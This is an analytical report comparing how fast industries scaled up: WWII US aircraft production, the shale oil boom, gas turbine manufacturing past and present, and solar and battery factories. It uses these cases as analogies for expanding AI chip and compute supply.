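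productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) finds that productivity in U.S. manufacturing, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, grew 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 but fell from 1941 to 1948. Capital grew 6.75% a year in the later period, while output per hour barely rose. Field measured output as the value manufacturers added to their materials, adjusted for changes in consumer prices, and labour as the number of full-time workers multiplied by their weekly hours. He included government-owned factories in capital. He attributes the fall in productivity to sudden changes in what factories made, hoarding and other effects of shortages, and enemy action that cut off resources.

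Field's figures for the war years are the weaker part of his case, because by 1944 about 40% of manufacturing output was munitions, which had no market price. He trusts the comparison between 1941 and 1948 more. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument.

Both findings can be true. Ilzetzki compared production lines with one another, so his method misses anything that changed productivity on all of them at once. He also counted only the hours spent building standard planes, not those spent at modification centres. Field measured all of manufacturing, including car factories that stood partly idle while engineers refitted them.

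Costs can also fall for every product while overall productivity falls, because factories keep switching to new products. Field illustrates this with the switch from B-24s to B-29s, and prices in the official history show how it could happen. A B-24 cost $304,391 in 1942, down from $379,162. A B-29 cost $893,730 in 1943 and $509,465 in 1945. If one B-29 was worth two B-24s, a factory that switched in 1943 would have raised the cost of the same bombing capacity by almost half, although both prices were falling. If it was worth three, the cost would have barely changed. Nobody knows the right number, because the government was the only buyer.

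Ilzetzki's result is more useful for forecasting the output of a single product under pressure. It suggests that forecasts that assume fixed output per factory will be too low, at least while the product stays the same. Field's result is a reason for concern about harm to other industries and about frequent changes of model.

### The case record

| Entry | American military aircraft |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | Foreign orders from 1938, then Roosevelt's call in May 1940. Output of all aircraft had grown less than 1.3x from 1937 to 1938 |
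| Starting size | 2,141 military planes in 1939. The industry was tiny next to the car industry, from which it later drew engines, parts and managers |
| Average and peak multiple | By weight, 2.3x a year from 1939 to 1944, with a best year of 3.7x in 1941. By number, 2.1x and 3.2x. All figures are national flows |
| Lead time | 18 months to the first plane from a new assembly plant and 31 months to full operation; about 21 months for an extension |
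| Slowest input | Factories and machine tools until late 1942, then aluminium until the summer of 1943, then possibly skilled labour |
| End of growth | The buyer had enough. Monthly output peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944, and the military then cut its orders |

The 1944 figures are only a lower bound on how many planes industry could have built, because the military stopped wanting more before manufacturers reached their limit. For most of 1943 the military still wanted more planes, yet growth in production by weight fell from 3.5x to 2.4x, which suggests a physical limit.

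### What a state at war could do

Much of the early expansion required no wartime powers. Britain and France got their planes by paying high prices and financing factories, which a rich company could also do. A company can also pay competitors to make its designs under licence. Pratt & Whitney licensed its engines to several car makers, and together they built more engines than its main rival, Wright Aeronautical, which had preferred to expand its own plants.

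After Pearl Harbor the government used powers that no company has. It stopped the production of passenger cars, which freed machines, metal and workers. It decided who could buy aluminium, whereas a private buyer can outbid other customers for a scarce input but cannot order them to stop buying. It also controlled wages and obtained exemptions from military service for large numbers of key technicians. In 1945 the army released 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant.

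The government could also accept losses that would ruin a company. It spent more than $23 million on a factory in New Orleans that completed two planes before the war ended. Afterward, it sold many of its plants for a small fraction of their cost.

But the government also caused some of the delays. It held up contracts for a summer in a dispute over profits, drafted trained workers out of the factories and kept changing the designs. A commercial industry might therefore grow faster than aircraft production did during the war.

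## The American shale oil boom, 2010–2014

A shale oil company could get oil within a few months of deciding to drill, whereas a new American aircraft plant in the Second World War took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. The shale boom therefore shows how fast an industry grew when it hardly had to wait for new capacity.

Shale oil lies in rock so dense that the oil barely flows. Its name in official statistics is tight oil, because some of the rock is not shale. Over a few weeks, a crew drills down a mile or more, then sideways through the layer that holds the oil. A second crew then cracks the rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, a step called hydraulic fracturing. The sand keeps the cracks open.

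Each shale well is a separate investment and costs roughly a thousandth as much as an Arctic or deep-sea project. A company can drill ten wells and look at the results before deciding about the next ten. The International Energy Agency (IEA) explains that short lead times and small, standard projects made it easier for new companies to borrow heavily. Shale companies also spread the risk over many wells and hedged against falling oil prices. In 2014 oil and gas companies issued about 10% of all American corporate bonds rated below investment grade.

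### Output, wells and rigs

The output figures below, in barrels a day (b/d), and the rig figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). The well figures come from the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

| Year | All crude oil (million b/d) | Oil wells drilled | Feet per oil well | Oil rigs | Gas rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.48 | 15,442 | 6,000 | 591 | 943 |
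| 2011 | 5.65 | 21,946 | 7,000 | 984 | 887 |
| 2012 | 6.50 | 27,863 | 7,800 | 1,357 | 558 |
| 2013 | 7.47 | 28,276 | 8,300 | 1,373 | 383 |
| 2014 | 8.76 | 29,741 | 9,000 | 1,527 | 333 |
| 2015 | 9.43 | 17,237 | 10,200 | 750 | 226 |
| 2016 | 8.83 | 8,501 | 11,500 | 408 | 100 |

Tight oil accounted for nearly all the net growth. Output was 0.5 million b/d in 2009 (EIA, *Wells drilled since start of 2014 provided nearly half of Lower 48*, 2016) and still under 1 million in 2010 (EIA, *Annual Energy Outlook 2014*, 2014). By 2012 it was about 2.3 million b/d, or 35% of all American crude production (EIA, *Tight oil-driven production growth reduces need for U.S. oil imports*, 2014). The IEA puts it at almost 4 million in 2014. EIA's *Future U.S. tight oil and shale gas production depends on resources, technology* (2016) gives 4.89 million for 2015. EIA had earlier reported only 4.6 million for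 that year's peak month, May, so these figures do not form a fully consistent series.

| Measure | Period | Total multiple | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight oil output | 2009–15 | 9.8 | 1.46x |
| Tight oil output | 2010–14 | about 4 | 1.4x |
| All crude output | 2010–14 | 1.6 | 1.12x |
| Oil wells drilled | 2010–14 | 1.9 | 1.18x |
| Feet drilled for oil | 2010–14 | 2.9 | 1.30x |
| Oil rigs | 2010–14 | 2.6 | 1.27x |
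| All rigs | 2010–14 | 1.2 | 1.05x |
| Capital spending, North America | 2009–14 | 2.2 | 1.17x |

Tight oil production grew about 1.66x a year from 2009 to 2012 and 1.29x a year from 2012 to 2015. Total crude production grew more slowly because tight oil was a small part of it at first, but the 16% rise in total crude in 2014 was still the fastest since 1940 (EIA, *U.S. oil production growth in 2014 was largest in more than 100*, 2015). The spending figures, from Bjorn's *North America tight oil spending to drop 40-50% from 2014 to 2016* (2015), include gas, offshore and Canadian projects and total $311 billion for 2014. The IEA's similar estimate of $300 billion was equivalent to 40% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies.

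Until 2012 most of the growth came from drilling more wells. Over the next two years the number drilled annually rose only 7%, yet national output grew by a larger amount each year. Annual growth in output per well drilled rose from about 30 b/d in 2012 to 43 in 2014, even though new wells also had to offset a larger decline in output from older ones. Wells were getting longer, and companies were getting better at fracturing the rock and drilling several wells from one site.

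The improvement is clearer over a longer period. EIA found that wells drilled in 2014 and 2015 supplied 48% of output in 2015, excluding Alaska. That is about 90 b/d per well. The equivalent share in 2007, from wells drilled in 2006 and 2007, was 22%. If drilling in those two years was between its 2005 and 2010 levels, those wells averaged 30 to 45 b/d, so output per new well at least doubled by 2015.

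Much of the equipment used in the oil boom was redirected from gas drilling. Between 2010 and 2014 the number of rigs drilling for oil rose by 936, while the number drilling for gas fell by 610. Oil's share of all working rigs rose from 38% to 82%. Gas companies had developed shale drilling earlier, and when gas became cheap the rigs moved to oil.

### Why constant drilling leads to a plateau

A shale well produces most in its first months, and its output then falls steeply. The IEA estimates that if all investment in tight oil and shale gas stopped, output would fall more than 35% within a year and a further 15% in the year after. The largest onshore fields in the Middle East decline by less than 2% a year, according to the IEA's *Declines in output from existing oil and gas fields have gathered speed*.

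Suppose a region produces 1 million b/d and would lose 35% of its output each year without new wells. Drillers have to add 350,000 b/d a year to keep output level. To raise output to 1.4 million b/d in a year, they have to add 750,000 b/d, almost half of which only makes up for the decline.

If drillers keep adding 750,000 b/d of new output every year, total output rises to 1.4 million b/d, then 1.66, 1.83 and 1.94 million, and levels off at about 2.14 million, where the annual decline equals the new output. Any stock with a 35% retirement rate follows the same arithmetic. To keep total output growing 1.4x a year, drillers would have to add 1.4x as much new output each year as the year before, from more wells or better ones. By the time the region produced 4 million b/d, they would need 1.4 million b/d of new output a year just to keep production level, which is more than the region produced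 at the start.

Real wells decline more slowly as they age, so a real plateau would be higher and come later. Even so, more than nine-tenths of the output from new wells in 2025 replaced what older wells had lost. New onshore wells outside Alaska supplied 2.9 million b/d that year, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), but output outside the offshore Gulf fields grew by only about 0.24 million b/d.

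Some analysts concluded from the steep decline in wells' output that the boom would be short. *Drilling Deeper* (2016) used decline rates, well quality and the number of sites left to drill to project that tight oil output from the major regions would peak before 2020. But tight oil output was 8.32 million b/d in 2023, according to EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?* EIA's own projections were also too low. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* projected 6.15 million b/d of crude for 2015, about a third less than the actual figure, even though it assumed an oil price more than twice as high as the real one. It projected 6.4 million b/d for 2025, but old and new wells together produced 13.6 million that year, although companies drilled only 8,862 oil wells, fewer than a third as many as in 2014. The new wells were on average twice as long as those drilled in 2014.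 Even a forecaster who predicted the decline rates perfectly would have underestimated output without also expecting wells to improve so much.

### How drilling responds to price

Newell and Prest (2019), in *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, estimated how strongly American producers respond to the oil price. Drilling responded more than completion (the work that gets a drilled well ready to produce, including fracturing) or production from finished wells. A 1% price rise led to 1.6% more drilling for shale and similar oil, and 1.3% more conventional drilling. Output per well fell as prices rose, probably because companies drilled poorer sites, so the net increase in supply was about 1.2% for shale and similar oil and 1.1% for conventional oil. If the same relationship held for large changes, a doubling of the price would triple shale drilling and multiply the supply from it by about 2.3.

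The price fall of 2014–2016 provides a rough check on the two estimates. American crude averaged about $93 a barrel in 2014 and $43 in 2016. The estimates imply that drilling should have fallen to 29–37% of its 2014 level, and the number of oil wells drilled fell to 29%. The match may be partly luck, because credit also became scarce. The IEA says the high-yield bond market essentially shut for shale companies in early 2016.

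Drillers later responded less to high prices. In 2022 oil averaged about $95 a barrel, slightly more than in 2014, yet companies drilled only 36% as many oil wells and 60% as many feet. Investors who had lost money in the boom now wanted dividends instead of growth, a policy the industry calls capital discipline. Inflation had also reduced what $95 could buy, and companies needed fewer wells to produce the same amount of oil. The figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed, but a forecast of drilling in 2022 based on how drillers behaved before 2014 would have been much too high.

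### What ran short

Fracturing crews were scarce early in the boom, so drilled wells had to wait for them. By 2014 sand was scarce in places, because companies were pumping more of it into each well and railways were struggling to deliver it. North Dakota had too few pipelines, so in 2013 producers sent more than half of its oil out by rail, which cost more. Western Texas also had too few pipelines in 2018, and producers there had to sell at a discount. A pipeline takes years to plan and build, so a company that could drill a well in weeks might still have no cheap way to deliver the oil.

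A lack of rigs does not seem to have limited growth after 2012. The number of rigs drilling for oil hardly rose in 2013, although the oil price was still high. But the total number of working rigs was 158 lower than the year before, so some rigs were idle. No shortage stopped national oil production from growing, and it grew faster in 2014 than in any earlier year of the boom.

### The price fall and the recovery

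Shale companies helped to end their own boom by adding so much oil that the market became oversupplied, and the price fell sharply from the middle of 2014. Output kept rising until the spring of 2015 because companies were still finishing wells. Drilling fell much faster than output. The oil rig count dropped from an average of 1,527 in 2014 to 320 in May 2016, but total crude output fell only 6% between 2015 and 2016, because companies had cut back to their best sites and more than 40% of American oil came from fields other than shale.

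Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2017) reports that North American spending on exploration and production fell by nearly $180 billion, or 60%, in the two years to 2016. In May 2015 Bjorn had expected a fall of 32%.

Drilling also restarted quickly. In October 2016 Laszlo Varro of the IEA said that shale companies were ready to go, while cancelled offshore projects would be very hard to revive, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*. By June 2017 the oil rig count was 2.3 times its low thirteen months earlier. In March 2016 EIA projected that output would fall to 8.2 million b/d in 2017, but it averaged 9.35 million. Few companies needed new rigs, since hundreds were idle.

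### The case record

| Entry | American shale oil |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | High oil prices after 2009, together with methods borrowed from shale gas. Output was close to zero in 2008 |
| Starting size | Under 1 million b/d in 2010. The gas industry already had more rigs than the oil industry |
| Average and peak multiple | Tight oil output, 1.46x a year from 2009 to 2015, and about 1.66x a year in the first half of that period. National flows |
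| Lead time | A few months for a well, years for a pipeline |
| Slowest input | Fracturing crews at first, then pipelines in some regions. None clearly limited the national total |
| End of growth | The price collapsed, partly because of the boom's own output |

Since growth ended when the price fell, these multiples are a lower bound on what the drillers could have done.

### Wells, rigs and AI chips

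AI chips and shale wells both lose value quickly, so their owners have to earn back the cost within a few years. A well's output falls, whereas a chip keeps running at its original speed but loses value because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If companies stopped buying chips, installed AI compute would stay roughly level until the old ones wore out or became too expensive to run. Shale output would drop by more than a third in a year if drilling stopped. AI companies therefore need less new capacity, relative to their total, than shale drillers do to keep that total from falling.

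The two industries differ more in how they add capacity. A data centre with spare power can add racks of chips in small steps, much as a shale company adds wells. But the chips come from fabs, and a new fab takes years to build. A chip corresponds to a well and a fab to a drilling rig, and the number of working rigs grew only 1.05x a year during the boom. Shale is therefore good evidence of how fast companies can expand with existing equipment, but weak evidence of how fast anyone can build more of it.

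AI chip designers can also take capacity from other buyers, as oil drillers took rigs from gas. In 2025, AI chip designers used about 12% of the most advanced wafers. If their share rose to 82%, as oil's share of rigs did, they could have nearly seven times as many wafers without any new fabs. But they already had nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so the supply of both would have to expand first.

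## The gas-fired power plant boom, 1999–2003

From 1999 to 2003, gas turbine makers supplied the fastest burst of power plant construction the United States had seen. When demand for turbines returned in the 2020s, they had no idle capacity to bring back, unlike shale companies, which had idle rigs they could restart when oil prices recovered.

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. Burning gas spins a shaft, which drives a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust also boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This yields about 50% more electricity from the same fuel.

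### Why developers wanted gas plants

For most of the twentieth century, American utilities had local monopolies and built the power plants, and regulators set prices that covered the cost. Between 1995 and 2002, 22 states and the District of Columbia began opening their electricity markets to competition. Independent companies could now build plants and sell the output at the wholesale market price. These "merchant" developers had no guaranteed customers, but they could keep the profit if their plants ran more cheaply than older ones.

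Gas suited developers well. It cost less than $2 per million British thermal units (BTU, a measure of heat) throughout the 1990s, according to *Siemens G-Class technology builds for the future*, a trade article. Turbines came in standard models, and developers could finish a plant in about two years, so they did not have to wait long for income. *Comparative Study on Energy R&D Performance*, an MIT study, found that gas-fired plants dominated generators' orders before the boom peaked.

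### Capacity added each year

| Year | New capacity, all fuels (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | about 13 |
| 2000 | about 25 |
| 2001 | about 45 |
| 2002 | 50–60 |
| 2003 | 48.8 |
| 2004 | about 20 |
| 2005–2010 | 12–21 a year |

The last row comes from EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). The 2003 figure is also EIA's, as reported in COMPRESSORtech2's *Gas-Fired Power Generation Increased In ‘18* (2019). The other rows are estimates from multi-year totals. ENR's *Power Reaches High Plateau* gives 83 GW for 1999 to 2001 and implies about 45 GW for 2001. Steady growth would split the remaining 38 GW into roughly 13 GW in 1999 and 25 GW in 2000.

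Capacity additions averaged 35 GW a year from 2000 to 2005, or 210 GW in total, according to *EIA projects smaller power generation additions through 2040*. Subtracting the other four years leaves 70–80 GW for 2002 and 2004 together. EIA (2022) names 2002 and 2003 as the record years for combined-cycle plants, so most of that capacity was probably added in 2002, making it the likely peak year.

On these estimates, annual additions grew by a factor of 1.8 a year from 1999 to 2001 and about 1.6 a year from 1999 to 2002. The peak was about four times the 1999 level, and it must have been a larger multiple of the mid-1990s level, since the boom had already begun in 1999. According to the EIA, companies added nearly 237 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, which was 81% of all the capacity they added.

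Total American generating capacity grew far more slowly than annual additions did. The 83 GW added by the end of 2001 increased total capacity by nearly 10%, or about 1.03x a year. Even in 2002, it grew by only about 6%.

Developers had planned much more. Schaal's *Why it happened?* puts merchant developers' plans at 380 GW in early 2001, when the country had 750 GW of capacity and the industry was growing 2–3% a year. At that rate, the country would not have needed all those plants for 14 to 21 years. ENR counted 300–400 GW of projects still to come after 2001 and reported that almost nobody expected developers to build them all. Companies added about 140 GW from 2002 to 2005. Even if all of it came from ENR's list, they built at most 35–47% of the listed capacity.

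### Reserving a turbine

Demand for gas turbines quickly exceeded what factories could make. Sales of new turbines had peaked at 9–10 GW a year in the mid-1980s. They passed 60 GW a year in the boom that began in 1997–98, according to *Footnote to History*, an account of Westinghouse's former turbine business. NS Energy (2000) called 1999 the best year ever for gas turbine orders and expected orders in 2000 to be over 40% higher.

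Turbine makers rationed their factory space, and buyers had to sign reservation agreements and pay nonrefundable deposits. *Footnote to History* calls this an unheard-of sellers' market. A buyer without a reservation had to wait for a production slot, in addition to the two years it took to build a plant.

This gave developers a reason to reserve turbines before they had a site, a permit or a loan. Order books could therefore include turbines for plants that developers would never build. *Footnote to History* suggests that independent producers may have fabricated some of the reasons for the boom.

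Turbine makers expanded production. American developers opened four times as much capacity in 2002 as in 1999, which required far more turbines. Some of these turbines may have come from manufacturing slots that would otherwise have gone to buyers in other countries, so the growth in American plants is an uncertain guide to the growth in factory output.

### The collapse

ENR reported that in late 2001 several analysts were still dismissing worries about a glut, though some thought the boom had already peaked. Schaal dates the shakeout from late 2001 to April 2002. He thinks the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001, when wholesale prices soared, had artificially prolonged the turbine boom.

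Platt's *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries* lists several causes of the bust: gas prices jumped in 2000–2001, Texas and New England had more plants than they needed, the energy trader Enron collapsed, and lenders withdrew credit from the whole sector.

Gas then stayed expensive, reaching $5 per million BTU by 2003 and $8 by 2005. A combined-cycle plant burns roughly 7 million BTU for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so its fuel cost rose from the $14 per megawatt-hour that developers had planned on to $35 by 2003 and $56 by 2005. The weaker developers gradually went bankrupt.

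2002 and 2003 were the two biggest years for plant completions, even though the shakeout was over by April 2002, because developers were finishing plants they had already started. A forecaster who tracked only completed plants would have seen the downturn about two years late.

| Entry | American gas-fired power plants |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | Competition in wholesale electricity from the late 1990s, with cheap gas |
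| Starting size | About 13 GW of new capacity in 1999, all fuels, when the boom had already begun |
| Average and peak multiple | About 1.6x a year from 1999 to 2002, with a best year of about 1.8x. National flows, partly estimated |
| Lead time | About two years for a plant, plus any wait for a turbine |
| Slowest input | Turbines, which makers rationed |
| End of growth | Buyers ran out of credit and profitable projects |

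### What happened to the factories

Gas capacity additions never returned to the rate of the boom. They partly recovered in 2018, when companies added 31.3 GW of generating capacity of all kinds, the most since 2003, including 19.3 GW of gas. In 2022 developers planned to open 7.8 GW of combined-cycle plants, according to Daily Energy Insider's *United States to add 7,775 ME of electricity-generating capacity*. EIA put this about 80% below the records set in 2002 and 2003, which implies that each was around 39 GW. Hardly any new gas capacity opened in 2024, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025).

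Turbine makers had little reason to keep large factories for a market like this. In 2014 the EIA projected that only 14 GW of capacity a year would be added from 2025 to 2040, across all fuels. People came to see fossil-fuel plant equipment as a declining business because countries were trying to cut carbon emissions, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese report based on an interview in Nikkei Asia.

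At the start of 2025 GE Vernova, formerly General Electric's energy business, was making 48 large turbines a year. It planned to make 70–80 by 2026, Megaproject (2025) reported, and buyers were already facing waits of five years or more. GE Vernova's target for the third quarter of 2026 was an output of 20 GW a year for customers worldwide. In 2002 and 2003, combined-cycle plants opened in the United States at a rate of 39 GW a year. Gas turbines provide about two-thirds of such a plant's capacity, so these plants needed about 26 GW of turbines a year, more than the company's target.

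### The queue in 2026

Data centres, whose growth is limited by electric power among other things, have helped revive demand for gas turbines. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries says world demand in 2025 was the highest since 2000, and expects it to exceed 100 GW again in 2026. Buyers ordered 38 GW in one quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026).

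Three companies make most large turbines. Jaffe (2026) compared their order books in August.

| Maker | Orders, August 2026 | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW a year in late 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | – |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | Twice its fiscal 2024 capacity by fiscal 2030 |

GE Vernova's total of firm turbine orders and slot reservations rose from 83 GW at the end of 2025 to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that it shipped 3 GW of turbines and signed contracts for 20 GW that quarter. Firm orders made up 53 GW of the total, and the other 63 GW were slot reservations, much like those of the late 1990s. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reported that 10 GW of reservations became orders that quarter.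 By the autumn, the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

If GE Vernova meets its expansion targets, it will finish delivering its 116 GW backlog at about the end of 2030. This is consistent with its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saying in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Mitsubishi's delivery slots for 2029 and 2030 are also tight. Kawasaki, which makes smaller turbines, has orders for about the next five years.

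Prices have risen too. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Mitsubishi's contract prices rose about 20% in a year. Takao Tsukui, the head of its American business, blamed wages, materials, suppliers and interest rates. GE Vernova's much larger increase is hard to explain by costs alone, and a long queue also makes it easier for manufacturers to charge more.

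The planned expansion is slower than the earlier boom. Going from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 is growth of 1.11x a year, and Mitsubishi's doubling over six years is 1.12x a year. The increase from 48 turbines to 70–80 was faster, at 1.2–1.3x a year if it took two years. In October 2025, Strazik did not yet see a justification for going beyond 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive, but nine months later his company was planning for 30 GW.

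### The makers' view of overbuilding

The turbine makers say they are not worried. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, argued in November 2026 that demand for electricity does not depend only on data centres and that the effect would be "limited" if some expected demand never appeared. Penrod (2026) reported in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* that utilities and independent producers placed 94% of the company's turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are data centre operators.

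These figures are less reassuring than they seem. A utility may be buying a turbine because it expects new data centres in its area, so the buyer's identity doesn't show whose demand the plant depends on. The 94% also combines utilities with independent producers, the buyers who failed after 2001. Utilities are safer because they can usually recover a plant's cost from their customers.

The makers' spending suggests more caution. Mitsubishi plans to spend over ¥100 billion (about $635 million) on doubling its capacity, and in October it announced a $490 million expansion of its factory in Savannah, Georgia (Pattanaik, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power reveals $490m expansion of Savannah facility*). That month GE Vernova doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). Siemens Energy announced additional buybacks of up to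 €9 billion in November (Windkraft-Journal, 2026, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*).

GE Vernova therefore has the money to grow faster than 1.11x a year. Shortages of parts or skilled workers may hold it back, but after the last bust it also has reason to prefer a long queue of orders to a factory that could stand empty in 2032. Its customers have few alternatives, although *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reported in September that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia had returned to the American market.

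## Solar panel and battery factories

Solar panel makers took the risk of building factories ahead of demand, which gas turbine makers now avoid. In 2024 the world's factories made 726 gigawatts (GW) of panels but had the capacity to make 1,405 GW, according to the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS, *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025*, 2025). Makers of lithium-ion battery cells have similar surplus capacity. Both industries mass-produce technical goods on specialised machines, as chip foundries do, so they show how fast such production can grow when companies take that risk.

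### Twenty years of solar manufacturing

Nearly all solar panels start as polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. Factories melt it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers about 0.13 millimetres thick and turn the wafers into cells, which generate electricity. They then wire the cells together behind glass to make a panel, or module. The industry measures panels by their power output in full sunlight.

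| Year | Panels made (GW) | Factory capacity (GW a year) | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 2006 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 2011 | 36.6 | 52 | 70% |
| 2013 | 39.9 | 60 | 66% |
| 2020 | 179 | 327 | 55% |
| 2023 | 612 | 1,103 | 56% |
| 2024 | 726 | 1,405 | 52% |

| Period | Panels made, average a year | Factory capacity, average a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–06 | 1.34x | 1.35x |
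| 2006–11 | 1.78x | 1.78x |
| 2011–13 | 1.04x | 1.08x |
| 2013–20 | 1.24x | 1.27x |
| 2020–23 | 1.51x | 1.50x |
| 2023–24 | 1.19x | 1.27x |
| 2004–24 | 1.38x | 1.40x |

Output doubled about every 26 months for twenty years. The highest reported growth was in 2007, when output rose to 1.92 times the previous year's level, but the survey added some countries that year, and without them the multiple is 1.83. The 2010 multiple of 1.90 is a more reliable peak.

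The world solar market was only about 1 GW in 2004. Subsidies in Germany and then Spain caused a demand shock, and Europe accounted for more than 80% of the market until 2010. A polysilicon shortage slowed growth at first. Once it eased, production grew rapidly, and panel prices fell steeply as Chinese factories opened. Installations rose so fast that several European governments cut their support, some retroactively. EIA found that production growth dropped from 78% a year in 2006–2011 to 4% a year over the next two years.

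The second boom, from 2020 to 2023, had a lower growth multiple but is more useful to a forecaster. In 2006 solar was a tiny industry that could take materials from larger ones. By 2020 it was almost 90 times bigger, and it still grew 1.5x a year for the next three years. Growth on that scale required new factories at every production step from polysilicon to panels.

Some of the growth came from better design. Makers reduced their polysilicon use from 5.6 grams per watt in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024 by cutting thinner wafers, wasting less silicon in cutting and making more efficient cells. Panel output rose 11.6-fold over those nine years, or 1.31x a year, while silicon use rose only about fourfold, or 1.17x a year. As with AI compute, factories therefore didn't have to expand as fast as output grew.

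Figures for 2025 differ depending on whether they count cells made or shipments. Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, estimates that factories made 878 GW of cells, about 15% more than in 2024. The industry's roadmap shows shipments levelling off at 706 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Early in 2026, forecasters expected manufacturing to stagnate or shrink by up to 16% that year. PV Tech reported that the trade group SolarPower Europe predicted a 24% fall in installations in China, the first decline there in over twenty years.

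### Chinese supply chains

Western countries and Japan pioneered solar technology, but in 2024 China made 93% of the world's polysilicon, 97% of its solar wafers, 90% of its cells and 86% of its panels. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* attributes China's lead to cheap labour and energy, a strong industrial base and steady government support.

Location helped too. Denain and Rivière describe how Chinese makers of robot gears accept low margins and invest aggressively, as solar and battery makers did before them. The gear makers' suppliers and customers are in the same industrial clusters, so they can improve a product much faster than Japanese competitors whose partners are far apart. Even experienced battery companies take longer to bring new production lines to full output in regions with few equipment makers and specialised workers to fix problems quickly, according to the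 IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

China makes production machinery as well as panels and cells. In 2024 it considered restricting exports of solar manufacturing equipment. In October 2025 it announced battery export controls that also covered machinery, then suspended them for a year. Such controls would achieve little if factories elsewhere could easily buy equivalent machines from other countries.

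Countries trying to build their own solar industries have made the most progress with panel assembly, the last step. India could assemble 61 GW of panels a year at the end of 2024, but in 2025 it could make only about 15 GW of cells and 6 GW of wafers a year. In the United States, tariffs and tax credits helped domestic factories raise their share of panel supply from around 15% in 2023 to about half in 2025, but the factories still depended largely on imported cells. Panel assembly capacity therefore overstates how much either country could produce without imports.

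### Why prices fell below cost

The price of a standard panel fell from 11.9 US cents per watt in January 2024 to 7.8 cents in December. China's solar industry association put the production cost at about 9.5 cents per watt, including tax. Polysilicon prices fell by about 40% over the same period, and every wafer maker lost money.

Companies had ordered factories while sales were booming. Output grew 1.62x in 2023 but only 1.19x in 2024, yet the industry opened another 300 GW of panel capacity in 2024. Once a company has paid for a factory, it is better off running it than closing it as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. Competition among many such companies can push the price below the full cost of production, including the factory. Some companies probably went further and sold at a loss to keep their customers. Jäger-Waldau also mentions political pressure in China to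 preserve manufacturing jobs.

New technology made the surplus worse. In 2024 a newer cell design called TOPCon rose from about 30% to 70% of world production, while the share of the older PERC design fell from 64% to around 20%. Companies that did not invest in new lines risked making cells that few customers wanted. Capacity statistics often still included the old lines, although many could no longer compete.

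A low utilisation rate is weak evidence of a glut, and prices below cost are better evidence. Panel factories never used more than about 74% of their stated capacity in any year from 2004 to 2024. They used 50% in 2021, and output grew 1.56x the next year.

The surplus eventually discouraged companies from building factories. The Chinese company LONGi delayed a 15 GW panel factory by 18 months, and Zhejiang Bangjie cancelled a 16 GW cell factory. In July 2025 the Chinese government announced plans to reduce overcapacity. Meanwhile, buyers benefited from the surplus. Worldwide investment in solar power fell 11.5% in 2025 while newly installed capacity rose 15%, so each dollar bought about 30% more capacity than the year before.

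### Announced, built and used battery capacity

Battery makers measure production by the energy the cells can store. One terawatt-hour (TWh) of cells is enough for roughly 15 million electric cars. Measures of the industry's size differ widely depending on whether they count announced capacity, finished factories or capacity in actual use.

| Measure | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| Planned by 2030, no final investment decision | 1.7 |
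| Planned by 2030, under construction or firmly committed | 4.2 |
| Built | 3.4, then more than 4 at the end of 2025 |
| Batteries put into use in 2024 | about 1.1 |
| Batteries put into use in 2025 | about 1.7 |

The plans and the first figure for built capacity come from the IEA's technology review, and the end-2025 figure comes from its electric vehicle report. Total use in 2025 is an estimate based on that second report, which puts vehicle batteries at 1.2 TWh, more than 70% of the total. If companies carried out every plan, the world would have more than 9 TWh of capacity, over five times what it used in 2025.

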